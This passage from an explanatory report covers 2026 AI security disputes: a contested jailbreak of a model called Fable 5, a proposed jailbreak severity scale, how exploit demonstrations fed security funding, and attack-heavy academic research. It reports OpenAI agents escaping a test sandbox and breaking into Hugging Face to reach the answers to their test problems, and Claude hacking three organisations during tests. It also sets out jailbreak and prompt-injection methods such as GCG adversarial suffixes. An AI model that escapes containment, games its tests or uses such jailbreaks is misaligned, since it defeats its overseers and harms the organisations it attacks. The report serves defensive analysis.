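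Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. Defenders need to ask a model to fix a file, explain the problem and write a test for the repair. The same request helps both attackers and defenders, so Moussouris thought blocking it would "only weaken the model for defense". Willison (2026) agreed, and thought officials without technical training had spent months hearing that models that can craft attacks were uniquely dangerous.

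On June 14, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. The hacker group AI Village helped draft it. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals had signed by the next day, including staff of Nvidia, Adobe and Google. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter is useful evidence of how defenders use these models, but weaker evidence about the Amazon report, because Moussouris seems to have been the only outside expert who had read the report.

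A company can take its model down while others check a reported jailbreak, even if it believes the jailbreak is minor. The blogger thezvi concluded in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have withdrawn Fable 5 because the government needs to be able to demand a withdrawal in an emergency.

Most of those involved had something to gain or lose. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to go public. The company was also in court with the administration, which had labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Sacks had accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get favourable regulation, but denied that the earlier disputes had anything to do with the controls.

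Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. The warning is more credible because a shutdown threatened that investment, though Jassy may not have expected a shutdown. Moussouris sells help with managing vulnerability reports and got the Amazon paper from Anthropic, but was also criticising the Commerce Department while sitting on one of its advisory committees. Many of the letter's signers wanted the models for their own work.

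### The fix and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many, but even a small increase can matter because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose, hypothetically, that Fable 5 receives a million harmless coding requests in a day and 100 attacks using Amazon's technique. A classifier that catches 99% of the attacks and flags an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests would stop 99 attacks and interrupt 5,000 more harmless requests, or about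 50 for every attack it stops.

Users see a notice when Fable 5 blocks a request, and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, so the new block adds little protection against what Amazon demonstrated. The block would matter more against an attacker who used the technique to look for flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, but nobody publicly tested that danger.

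In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that defenders now had to use a weaker model for some routine work, and that most would never qualify for access to Mythos. Moussouris also thought that, to avoid similar treatment, other American companies would make their safeguards too sensitive. Anthropic was able to block the technique, although Moussouris had first predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix it. But the fix also hindered defenders, as Moussouris had predicted.

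Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response.

### Four ways to measure a jailbreak

When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic proposed a common way to score jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it with the severity scores that security teams already use for software flaws. The proposal has four criteria:

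- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker models.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

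Anthropic later published more detail on the scoring. An evaluator adds the four scores to get a provisional level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Evaluators can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer had no quick way to block it.

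The table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding and to an imagined universal jailbreak that a specialist team spent months building and reported only to the model's developer. The ratings are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic.

| Criterion | Amazon's finding | Imagined universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None: weaker models found the same flaws | Very high: expert-level attacks that no other available model can produce |
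| Breadth | Low: several flaws, but one kind of task | Very high: works on most kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Medium: a simple request, then several manual steps | High: works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | High: an ordinary request that anyone might make | None: months of specialist work, kept confidential |
| Overall | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

Amazon's finding was very easy to discover, but it gets the lowest level because its zero for capability gain overrides the other three scores. If an evaluator gave it even a small score for capability gain, the other three would count and the level could rise. The result depends on which other models the evaluator uses for comparison and how hard the test code is, which were the points in dispute in June.

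Publishing a jailbreak can also raise its severity under this system. If the specialist team posted the universal jailbreak online, its discoverability would rise from zero to the maximum, even though the model would be no easier to trick.

Scores can also change because the rest of the world changes. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before then would have scored highly, but the same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner can detect the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure what one more jailbreak adds, but not the total danger, which could be growing as more models become able to find serious flaws.

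Four days before the controls ended, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which proposes judging jailbreaks by universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality, unlocks and diffusion largely match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works only for a single reply or also through a long conversation or a long task by an AI agent. CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce the jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, and then score it. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, comes from companies whose own products it would grade, and its first test case is a report that one of those companies had an obvious interest in calling minor.

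At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's website still described the cyber framework as an early draft. The framework does not cover tricks that only make Claude reveal its instructions, so it would not have covered that part of Pliny's post. Anthropic was taking reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne and said it was also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

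### Acting before anyone had agreed on the danger

Anthropic told officials on Friday that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same. The officials answered that it unlocked dangerous capabilities. The two sides had no agreed test to show who was right, and no third party they both trusted to judge. Kahn cites an Axios report that choosing Moussouris as a reviewer may have made things worse, because the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat".

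Acting before the evidence is available can still make sense, because a successful attack on a bank or a power grid would be irreversible, while Anthropic could restore a model within hours of a decision to do so. If officials thought there was even a small chance that Amazon had found a way to access Mythos's full abilities, a pause of a few days was a reasonable precaution. They may also have had secret intelligence that strengthened the case for one.

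That argument supports a short pause ending in a test. By Friday evening, Anthropic had found that other public models could discover the flaws described in the report. Government testers could probably have repeated that comparison and tried the technique on harder code within days, but the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

The US government had also reacted differently to another jailbreak. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing, according to CNAS, and that model stayed available. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. This could be a consistent policy, since a narrow jailbreak of a very capable model can be worse than a universal jailbreak of a weaker one. But it justifies the controls only if the Fable 5 jailbreak gives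 access to the model's stronger abilities. Anthropic denied that it does, and the government never publicly showed that it does.

On June 18, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two House members from each party asked the Commerce Department what evidence it had based the controls on, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access. They understood that Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company without a general rule. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers behind it were never designed for AI systems that anyone can use online.

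An agreed scale might not have prevented the shutdown, given the suspicions about China and the NSA's earlier campaign. But it would have required officials to say whether they were acting on Amazon's finding or on something else. Without one, other companies can't tell which reports might get their models withdrawn. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, told reporters that the order could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. It could also make outside researchers more hesitant to report a minor flaw if they think officials might respond by withdrawing a tool they and their customers use.

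## How demonstrations feed startups, venture funding and acquisitions

Many of the firms that publish attacks on AI systems also sell protection against them. The startup Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot and published its findings in June 2025. By that autumn the network security company Cato Networks had bought Aim for $300 million to $350 million, according to *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, by the market research firm Forrester. The exploit probably helped Aim sell. But Forrester says Cato bought it to add AI governance to its platform, and security vendors bought seven other AI security startups in the same 18 months, most of them without an exploit nearly as famous.

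### Three routes from an exploit to a company

Some researchers build a company on an attack they discovered. In July 2023 a group that included Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University published an automated way to find jailbreaks. Their program searched for strings of odd text that could be added to a forbidden request to make a model comply. They found the strings using models whose weights anyone could download, and some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots. Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson later founded Gray Swan, which tests AI models and sells protection for them.

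The attack brought Kolter and Fredrikson publicity and knowledge of how models fail that few other people had. But it may not be why their company, Gray Swan, exists. They had studied attacks on machine learning for years and could have started a security firm anyway once businesses began buying chatbots. Gray Swan has since raised $40 million from Madrona and Wing Venture Capital, CyberMaterial reported. It continues to collect new attacks through its prize contests.

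Other firms publish exploits to win customers for a product they already sell. Zenity started in 2021, before ChatGPT, and first sold security for simple business apps that employees build without writing code. In August 2024 its co-founder Michael Bargury showed at the Black Hat security conference how an attacker could turn Microsoft's Copilot against the company using it. Two months later Zenity closed a $38 million funding round, according to CRN's *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026). Its backers include Microsoft's venture fund, M12, even though Zenity regularly exposes flaws in Microsoft's products.

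This kind of research works as advertising. A security manager who reads about Zenity's attack on Amazon's AgentCore learns about both a problem and a company that sells a solution. Readers who don't buy anything may still get something useful, such as a warning to check the permissions an agent starts with.

HiddenLayer, a Texas company founded in 2022, sells software that checks AI models for tampering. In May 2026 its researchers analysed a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The copy contained a program that steals information from Windows computers. It had spent 18 hours at the top of the site's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads, according to SkillSafe's *Open-OSS/privacy-filter*. Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer's report. The finding was good for HiddenLayer's business, but it was also evidence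 of real criminal activity rather than a laboratory demonstration.

In 2023 the Swiss startup Lakera released Gandalf, a free online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Each level adds another defence. Lakera records the attacks players type and uses them to train Lakera Guard, a product that screens prompts before they reach a customer's model.

Lakera raised $20 million in July 2024, bringing its total to $30 million. *Lakera snags $20 million* (Goldman, 2024) reported that the game had millions of users, including Microsoft, which used it for security training. David Haber, Lakera's chief executive, said the game was producing tens of thousands of new attacks a day. *Investing in Lakera to help protect GenAI apps from malicious prompts*, by Carbonara, Arnon and colleagues at Citi Ventures, Citi's investment arm, said the attack data was what "truly differentiates"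 Lakera from its rivals and called it a "data moat", meaning an advantage that competitors would struggle to copy.

In 2025 the security company Check Point agreed to buy Lakera for about $300 million, ten times what Lakera had raised by the previous summer. In *Congratulating Lakera on its recent acquisition*, Purushotham (2025), the head of Citi Ventures, mentioned the training data again, along with Haber's early interest in securing AI agents.

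Lakera offers the clearest evidence of a link between exploits and funding, because its investors named the collected attacks as a reason for investing, though they also had other reasons. Carbonara and colleagues first cited a survey in which 67% of large companies said they were already using or introducing generative AI, and they praised the founders' experience. Citi and Dropbox were both customers and investors, so they could judge the product by using it. Investors also write their announcements as marketing, after they have decided to invest.

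Carbonara told Goldman that prompt injection was "the first place people will be focused". That is a forecast of what customers will worry about, and an investor can profit from it even if other risks prove more harmful.

### What the funding totals count

"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attack, as Lakera does, or using AI to do security work, as Corma does. Corma raised a $60 million seed round to build an AI model for defenders, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Corma raised $60M from Sequoia to build the defensive AI*. A recording of a chatbot leaking a customer's email gives companies a reason to buy a product like Lakera Guard, but it does little to support investing in Corma, whose investors are betting that AI has become good at security work. A funding total that combines the two is a poor measure of how attacks on AI systems affect investment.

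Forrester's count of acquisitions is one of the clearest, because it covers only startups that secure companies' own AI. The largest are Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI for $650 million and Cisco's purchase of Robust Intelligence for an estimated $500 million. Forrester puts the total at "upwards of $2.0 billion", but the eight prices it lists, several of them estimates, add up to about $2.5 billion.

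DataTribe, which invests in young cybersecurity companies, counts deals instead of dollars. Its figures cover seed rounds, the first substantial money a startup raises from investors. AI security was the largest category in the second quarter of 2026, and all but one of its startups were securing AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026). Zorz (2026) reported in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* that AI security's share rose again in the third quarter. DataTribe put startups that use AI to run security operations in a separate category, which tied for second place.

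Software Strategies Blog used records from the database company Crunchbase to examine 175 "AI security" startups, and attributed $414 million in funding to the security of AI and language models. HiddenLayer's latest round, reported in SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026), equals about a quarter of that sum.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
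|---|---|---|
| Forrester | More than $2 billion | Eight acquisitions over 18 months, up to autumn 2025 |
| Software Strategies Blog | $414 million | Series A, B and C rounds (those after seed), January 2024 to December 2025 |
| DataTribe, second quarter of 2026 | Almost 25% | Share of cybersecurity seed deals, by number |
| DataTribe, third quarter of 2026 | More than 33% | The same |
| HiddenLayer, September 2026 | $100 million | One company's Series B round |

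Investors seem to have made more AI security seed deals in the third quarter, so the larger share wasn't simply due to a fall in other deals. The total number of cybersecurity seed deals fell in both quarters, but only slightly in the third. If it had fallen from 100 in the second quarter to 95 in the third, for example, the number of AI security deals would have risen from about 25 to at least 32. The shares don't measure how much money was involved.

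Buyers paid roughly six times as much for eight startups as investors put into the whole field's Series A, B and C rounds, which totaled $414 million over a slightly longer period. The two sources may define the field differently, and the funding total excludes seed money. Still, prices like these gave investors a good reason to fund another startup, even if they had never watched an exploit.

Other reports use the label "AI security" much more loosely. *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In September 2026* (Whiting, 2026) gives Cyera as an example. Cyera's product finds and protects a company's data wherever it is stored. AI agents make that more urgent, but companies would need it without them. Fortune (2026) reported a $400 million round for Cyera in January, and the company raised another $600 million in June and $400 million in September. That is $1.4 billion in one year, about nine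 times what HiddenLayer has raised since it was founded, so Cyera would account for most of any "AI security" total that included it.

Whiting (2026), in *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In October 2026*, also calls Armadin an AI security heavyweight, although Armadin uses AI to attack its customers' networks to find weak points. Crunchbase (2026) included CrowdStrike's $740 million purchase of SGNL, which manages who can access which systems, among the AI-related deals of early 2026. Including it is defensible because companies increasingly have to manage access for agents as well as staff. Estimates of how much money went to protecting AI therefore depend heavily on which deals are counted.

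### Whether demonstrations brought in the money

Funding rounds and acquisitions often come soon after demonstrations. Zenity closed its round two months after Bargury's talk, Cato bought Aim within months of EchoLeak, and HiddenLayer raised its $100 million four months after its report on the fake privacy tool.

These intervals prove very little, because security firms publish often. If a firm publishes a finding every two months, any funding round it announces will come within two months of one. Four research teams published attacks on AI agents in about ten days in July 2026, so an investment on almost any date that month would have followed a demonstration.

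Some funding rounds that seem to respond to news of an AI security incident were also agreed before the news came out. SiliconANGLE's *AI-native endpoint security startup Glow is born a unicorn after raising $180M* (2026) reports that Glow, which protects laptops and other devices, announced a $180 million round on July 22, 2026. OpenAI had admitted the day before that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Four venture firms led Glow's round together and must have agreed its terms before OpenAI's announcement.

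The general AI boom is a strong rival explanation for this funding. Zorz reported that investors put $187.25 billion into American startups of all kinds in the first three quarters of 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure. Fortune (2026) cited a Crunchbase calculation that more than 40% of seed and Series A money early in the year went into rounds of at least $100 million. In that market, a large round is weaker evidence that investors are especially enthusiastic about a company than it would have been in 2023. *AI is reviving tech sectors that VCs had all but forgotten* (Lazarus, 2026) counted cybersecurity among the fields that the boom had brought back into favour.

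The boom can't fully explain the growth of AI security, however. In the third quarter of 2026, seed deals across all sectors reached their highest level in about three years, while those in cybersecurity fell. Because AI security grew as the wider field shrank, something specific to it must have attracted investors.

That attraction may have been the growing number of companies using AI. HiddenLayer's annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in a year, to tens of millions of dollars, and it gained more than 50 new platform customers. Because customers paid that money, investors' excitement can't explain the growth. Cyera's chief executive, Yotam Segev, said that large companies want to be able to trust AI agents before using more of them, Whiting reported.

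The effects of growing AI use and public exploits on demand are hard to separate, because a company buys protection only if it has an AI system and believes someone could attack it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 companies in an industry use AI agents and 20% of them think they need protection, which makes 20 customers. Later, 300 companies use agents and demonstrations have raised the share who think they need protection to 30%, which makes 90 customers. Wider use alone would have added 40 customers, and the demonstrations alone would have added 10. The other 20 new customers came from the combination. The demonstrations matter in this example, but they would have added few customers if few companies had been using agents.

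The companies that bought startups had motives even less connected to any particular exploit. Forrester says they wanted expert staff, a quicker way to a finished product and evidence that large companies would pay. Above all, they didn't want to be the only major vendor "without an AI security story". Demonstrations helped create the expectation that every vendor should have such a story, but after the first few acquisitions, competitors could react to the acquisitions themselves.

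Demonstrations probably influence which problems investors choose more than how much they spend in total. In 2024, after people had been sharing prompt-based attacks for a year and a half, Citi wanted a company that screened prompts. By the spring of 2026, nearly every seed-stage startup in DataTribe's AI security category was securing agents. Published attacks had moved from chatbots to agents over the same period, but so had the products that companies were buying, so either could explain the change in investment.

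### The breach of Hugging Face

A real breach can alarm investors more than any demonstration, and one occurred in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and given them test problems in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped the sandbox and searched for the answers to the problems.

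OpenAI had some warning. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that in May agents used Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, to communicate with one another, and that in early July they caused an outage by compromising it. They then found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to escape the sandbox. On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face, and they eventually reached the production database that held the answers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

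Hugging Face shut the intruders out two days later without knowing who was behind the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that the intruders had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, and that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that the system was its own. A model that OpenAI used only internally had carried out most of the attack, along with GPT-5.6 Sol.

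Anthropic then checked its records and found that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests because a misunderstanding had left the models' environment open. Semafor's *Anthropic says Claude AI model hacked three companies* reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into at least five companies in all.

The Hugging Face breach was a real incident, so it is useful for comparison with staged demonstrations. It can't have started the rush into AI security, because DataTribe already had AI security as the largest seed category in April to June, before the breach. Straiker, which secures AI agents, announced $64 million in funding in late June, and WitnessAI had announced $58 million in January, according to CRN. SiliconANGLE's *Cyera raises $600M at $12B valuation amid flurry of cybersecurity investments* (2026) described three cybersecurity companies announcing funding rounds on one day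 in June.

The breach may have contributed to the increase that followed, from almost a quarter of seed deals to more than a third. But investors agreed to some of the third quarter's deals before July 21, and one quarter's change could be chance. HiddenLayer's round came six weeks after OpenAI's announcement, which might have been long enough for the news to affect it. The company's revenue had been growing quickly throughout the previous year, so it would probably have found investors anyway.

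Some investors used the breach to promote investments they had already made. The venture firm Activant Capital published *Cyber Risk is Going to Peak* (2026) two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The essay treated the breach as proof that attackers currently have the advantage, and predicted that AI would restore the balance by repairing flaws automatically. It named several companies doing this, including Strix, which was already in Activant's portfolio.

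The essay also acknowledges that every reported exploit makes customers more nervous about letting an AI change their code without human approval. News of an AI system misbehaving may therefore help companies that protect against AI agents and hurt companies that sell the agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a different lesson that suited his company, which is built on sharing models. He said that no company would solve AI safety by working in secret and called for every defender to have broad access to AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

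### Cathedral and Anthropic

On October 26, 2026, The Washington Post reported that a security startup called Cathedral had gained access to Anthropic's business systems. Four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and to companies.

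According to Cathedral's draft report, its AI agents found a way into Anthropic's systems in less than 12 hours. They went through ordinary software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales and administration, rather than attacking Claude, and reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Cathedral said that it had worked within Anthropic's programme for outside researchers and accessed as little data as possible. It described the result as a wake-up call for American companies.

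Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. These held some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done.

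The two also differ over how long the attack took. Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the outside products. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that, if so, the 12 hours cover only the part of the search that worked. Both claims can be true, but a reader who hears only the 12-hour figure will think Anthropic is much easier to break into than a reader who hears both claims will.

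The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, to review the report. Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that outside software connected to a company's systems is a risk for almost everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed it better. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarized his review in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Stamos is not a habitual opponent of Anthropic, and in June he led the open letter against the export controls on its models.

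Cathedral's critics can point to several conflicts of interest. The startup sells the kind of service that its report made look necessary. A co-founder, Gavin Kliger, had been the Pentagon's chief data officer and was involved in the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*. The report circulated inside the government, where an unnamed official was alarmed that "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) adds that at least three federal agencies have contracts with Cathedral. Anthropic also had a strong incentive to play down the intrusion.

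The flaws were nonetheless real. Anthropic closed the route and stopped using the affected software until its suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

Cathedral raised its $160 million in July, three months before the demonstration, in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. The demonstration therefore did not attract that money, which instead paid for the demonstration. A startup with that much to spend can afford to attack a famous company for days, and its investors benefit if the result helps it win contracts. Part of the apparent link between exploits and investment may arise this way, when funding pays for exploits that people later credit with attracting it.

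### What a seller's exploit tells a buyer

A working exploit gives a buyer reliable evidence that a product had a specific weakness. That evidence is valuable to a buyer who uses the product, whatever the seller's motives were. The exploit also shows that the seller employs people who can find such weaknesses.

A demonstration can show that a weakness exists, but it reveals much less about how common the weakness is, because sellers choose their targets and publish their successes. If a firm attacks 20 companies and gets into one, its report will describe that one. A buyer can ask what happened with the other 19, how long the unsuccessful attempts took, and how much of the work people did by hand.

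An exploit also doesn't show that the seller's product would have stopped it. Cathedral proved that its agents could get into Anthropic, which is a different skill from keeping other agents out. In the Hugging Face breach, nobody tricked OpenAI's models with a hidden instruction, so a product that screens prompts for them would have had nothing to detect. A better-sealed sandbox might have helped. A salesperson for a prompt filter could still mention the breach, and a worried customer might not notice that the product addresses a different problem.

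Even by sellers' own figures, their filters let some attacks through. Carbonara and colleagues wrote that Lakera's models caught more than 97.6% of malicious prompts and wrongly flagged 0.16% of harmless ones, "according to user testing". At those rates, the filter would miss up to 24 of every 1,000 malicious prompts and interrupt 1,600 of every million harmless ones. That may be acceptable for a shop's chatbot, but 24 successful attacks would be far too many for an agent that can make payments.

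The figures also depend on which attacks the testers used. People who play Gandalf know they are attacking a chatbot and usually write that way, whereas the EchoLeak email read like routine instructions to an employee. A filter trained largely on the game could score very well on similar attempts and still miss that email, although Lakera also trains on attacks from its own researchers and public sources.

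This kind of product has done poorly in tests where the attacker adapts to the filter. In 2025 researchers from Lancaster University and Mindgard tried to get malicious prompts past six detectors, including ones from Microsoft, Meta and Protect AI. Some of the detectors missed every prompt when the researchers changed how the characters were written. Mindgard sells security testing, so it gains when other firms' defences fail, but this conflict of interest is less worrying than Cathedral's because anyone with access to the detectors can repeat the experiment. The study tested each detector on its own, while a customer would normally use one alongside other protections.

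Customers seem to have noticed the problem. Vendors at the RSA Conference, a large annual security event, indicated that their customers mostly ran these products in monitoring mode, which raises an alarm but doesn't block anything. CyberMaterial reported that they knew of no successful large-scale use of the blocking features. Monitoring can still be worthwhile, since somebody may see an attack in time to limit the damage. But a company that bought a filter after watching an agent send out private data may not realize that, in this mode, the filter wouldn't stop the agent from doing it again.

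Limiting each agent to the permissions it needs had the best result of any protective measure in DataTribe's second-quarter report, and it doesn't require a filter. Fewer than 20% of organisations that did this had a security incident, compared with more than two thirds of the others, according to Help Net Security. Careful organisations probably differ from careless ones in other ways too, so the permissions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Still, the result fits what happened at Amazon, where narrower permissions limited the damage from Zenity's attack even if the attack still manipulated the agent. A buyer can ask any seller how much the product would add once those permissions are in place.

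## How demonstrated attacks steer academic research

Academic careers depend on publications, and in AI security an attack is usually easier to publish than a defence. Researchers only have to show that a new attack worked, but for a new defence they have to argue that it will also withstand attacks nobody has tried yet. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, made the general point that observing a failure can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can establish that it is secure.

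If each new kind of attack has only a 5% chance of breaking a defence, and the attempts are independent, the defence has a 36% chance of surviving 20 of them and an 8% chance of surviving 50. Whoever breaks it can write a paper about the one attempt that worked.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) adds practical reasons why more attacks are published than defences. Every new model gives attackers a new target, so a researcher can try a known technique on it and present the result as a discovery. An attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model in favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work on many models without making them slower or less useful. Defences can also cost far more. A university laboratory can copy a neural network by taking physical measurements of the chip it runs on with ordinary equipment, but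 preventing this may require redesigning the chip. Companies often keep their defences secret, so the published record would probably contain more attacks than defences even if people put equal effort into both.

### Counting attacks and defences

Zhang started with 16 overview papers that summarise research on AI security and privacy, in areas ranging from speech recognition to language models. Zhang sorted the works they cite by main contribution, set aside those that were neither attacks nor defences, and removed duplicates. That left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks for every defence. The imbalance was larger at security conferences and journals than at those devoted to AI:

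| Where the papers appeared | Attack | Defence | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All venues | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |

Attack papers outnumbered defence papers at all four leading security conferences, by 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security. Several large AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, had slightly more defence papers than attack papers. Zhang suspects that security reviewers favour attacks, but some of the difference may come from where researchers choose to submit their work. For example, a defence that consists of a new way to train a model suits an AI conference.

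The overall ratio of attacks to defences depends heavily on which overview papers are counted. One overview of attacks that need no access to a model's internals cites 172 attacks and 5 defences. Another, of mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input won't alter a model's answer, cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Across all 16 overviews, with duplicates included, the ratio is 1.40. It falls to 1.10 without the paper that cites 172 attacks, and rises to 1.92 without the one that cites 162 defences. Attacks outnumber defences in all three calculations, but by an uncertain margin.

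Zhang examined another group of surveys and found an average of 2.15 attacks per defence across the 15 for which a ratio could be computed. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance, because a survey with twice as many attacks as defences and one with half as many average 1.25, not 1. The median is 1.81. The average leaves out a survey on making models forget data, for which Zhang lists 14 attacks and 68 defences. Including it would lower the average to 2.03. Among the four surveys on language models, the ratio ranges from 0.81 to 5.13.

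Zhang acknowledges that relying on overviews has other drawbacks. The citations include only the work that the overviews' writers thought worth mentioning. Overviews also take a long time to write and review, so they miss recent work, which almost certainly explains why both counts fall after 2022. Some labels are debatable too. Zhang counts tools for evading facial recognition as attacks, though the people who use them would probably call them protection.

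Attack papers pulled ahead around 2016, and their lead was largest in 2021. Viral jailbreaks can't have caused this, because DAN did not appear until December 2022. In those years, researchers were mostly attacking image recognition systems. *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017* (Krakovna, 2017) described altered pictures that still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) discussed why nobody yet had a completely effective defence.

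### What viral jailbreaks did change

Jailbreaks probably attracted some researchers to language models, but ChatGPT's popularity would have attracted many of them anyway. Membership inference, which means working out whether a model's training data included a particular text, produces nothing that people would share on Reddit. Yet one of Zhang's overviews describes a surge of membership inference attacks on language models after OpenAI released its GPT models, so a popular product can evidently prompt many attack papers without a viral exploit.

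The jailbreakers' influence is easier to trace in the material academics used. Shen and colleagues built their study from prompts that people had posted online, and *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) describes another study that drew on a crowdsourced collection of prompt injections. Academics at first published little of their own. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*, a survey from August 2023, discussed 15 papers on the models' vulnerabilities, and only 3 of those had passed peer review.

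The most influential academic jailbreak also drew on an idea from amateurs, who had noticed that a chatbot that begins its reply by agreeing to a request will usually go on to fulfil it. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) made this kind of agreeable opening the goal of an automated search for jailbreaks. The method, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of odd text to a request, tries many small changes to the string, and keeps those that make an agreeable reply more likely. Searching across several requests and several models at once produced strings that worked much more widely.

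GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an open model. Against commercial models, its attack strings succeeded up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude.

The search method came from academic work rather than Reddit. It closely resembled AutoPrompt, a technique from 2020, and several of the researchers had spent years attacking image classifiers. One of them, Zico Kolter, joked in a talk that December that he had thought "I was finally out" of the subject (Kolter, 2023, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*).

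Viral jailbreaks made it easier to justify publishing the GCG attack in full. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies first, then released the paper and its code, and Carnegie Mellon publicised the work in *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. On the project's website, the researchers argued that any dedicated team could have discovered the method, and that releasing it would add little harm for the time being because handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread. They said they hoped to encourage more research.

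### The influence of GCG

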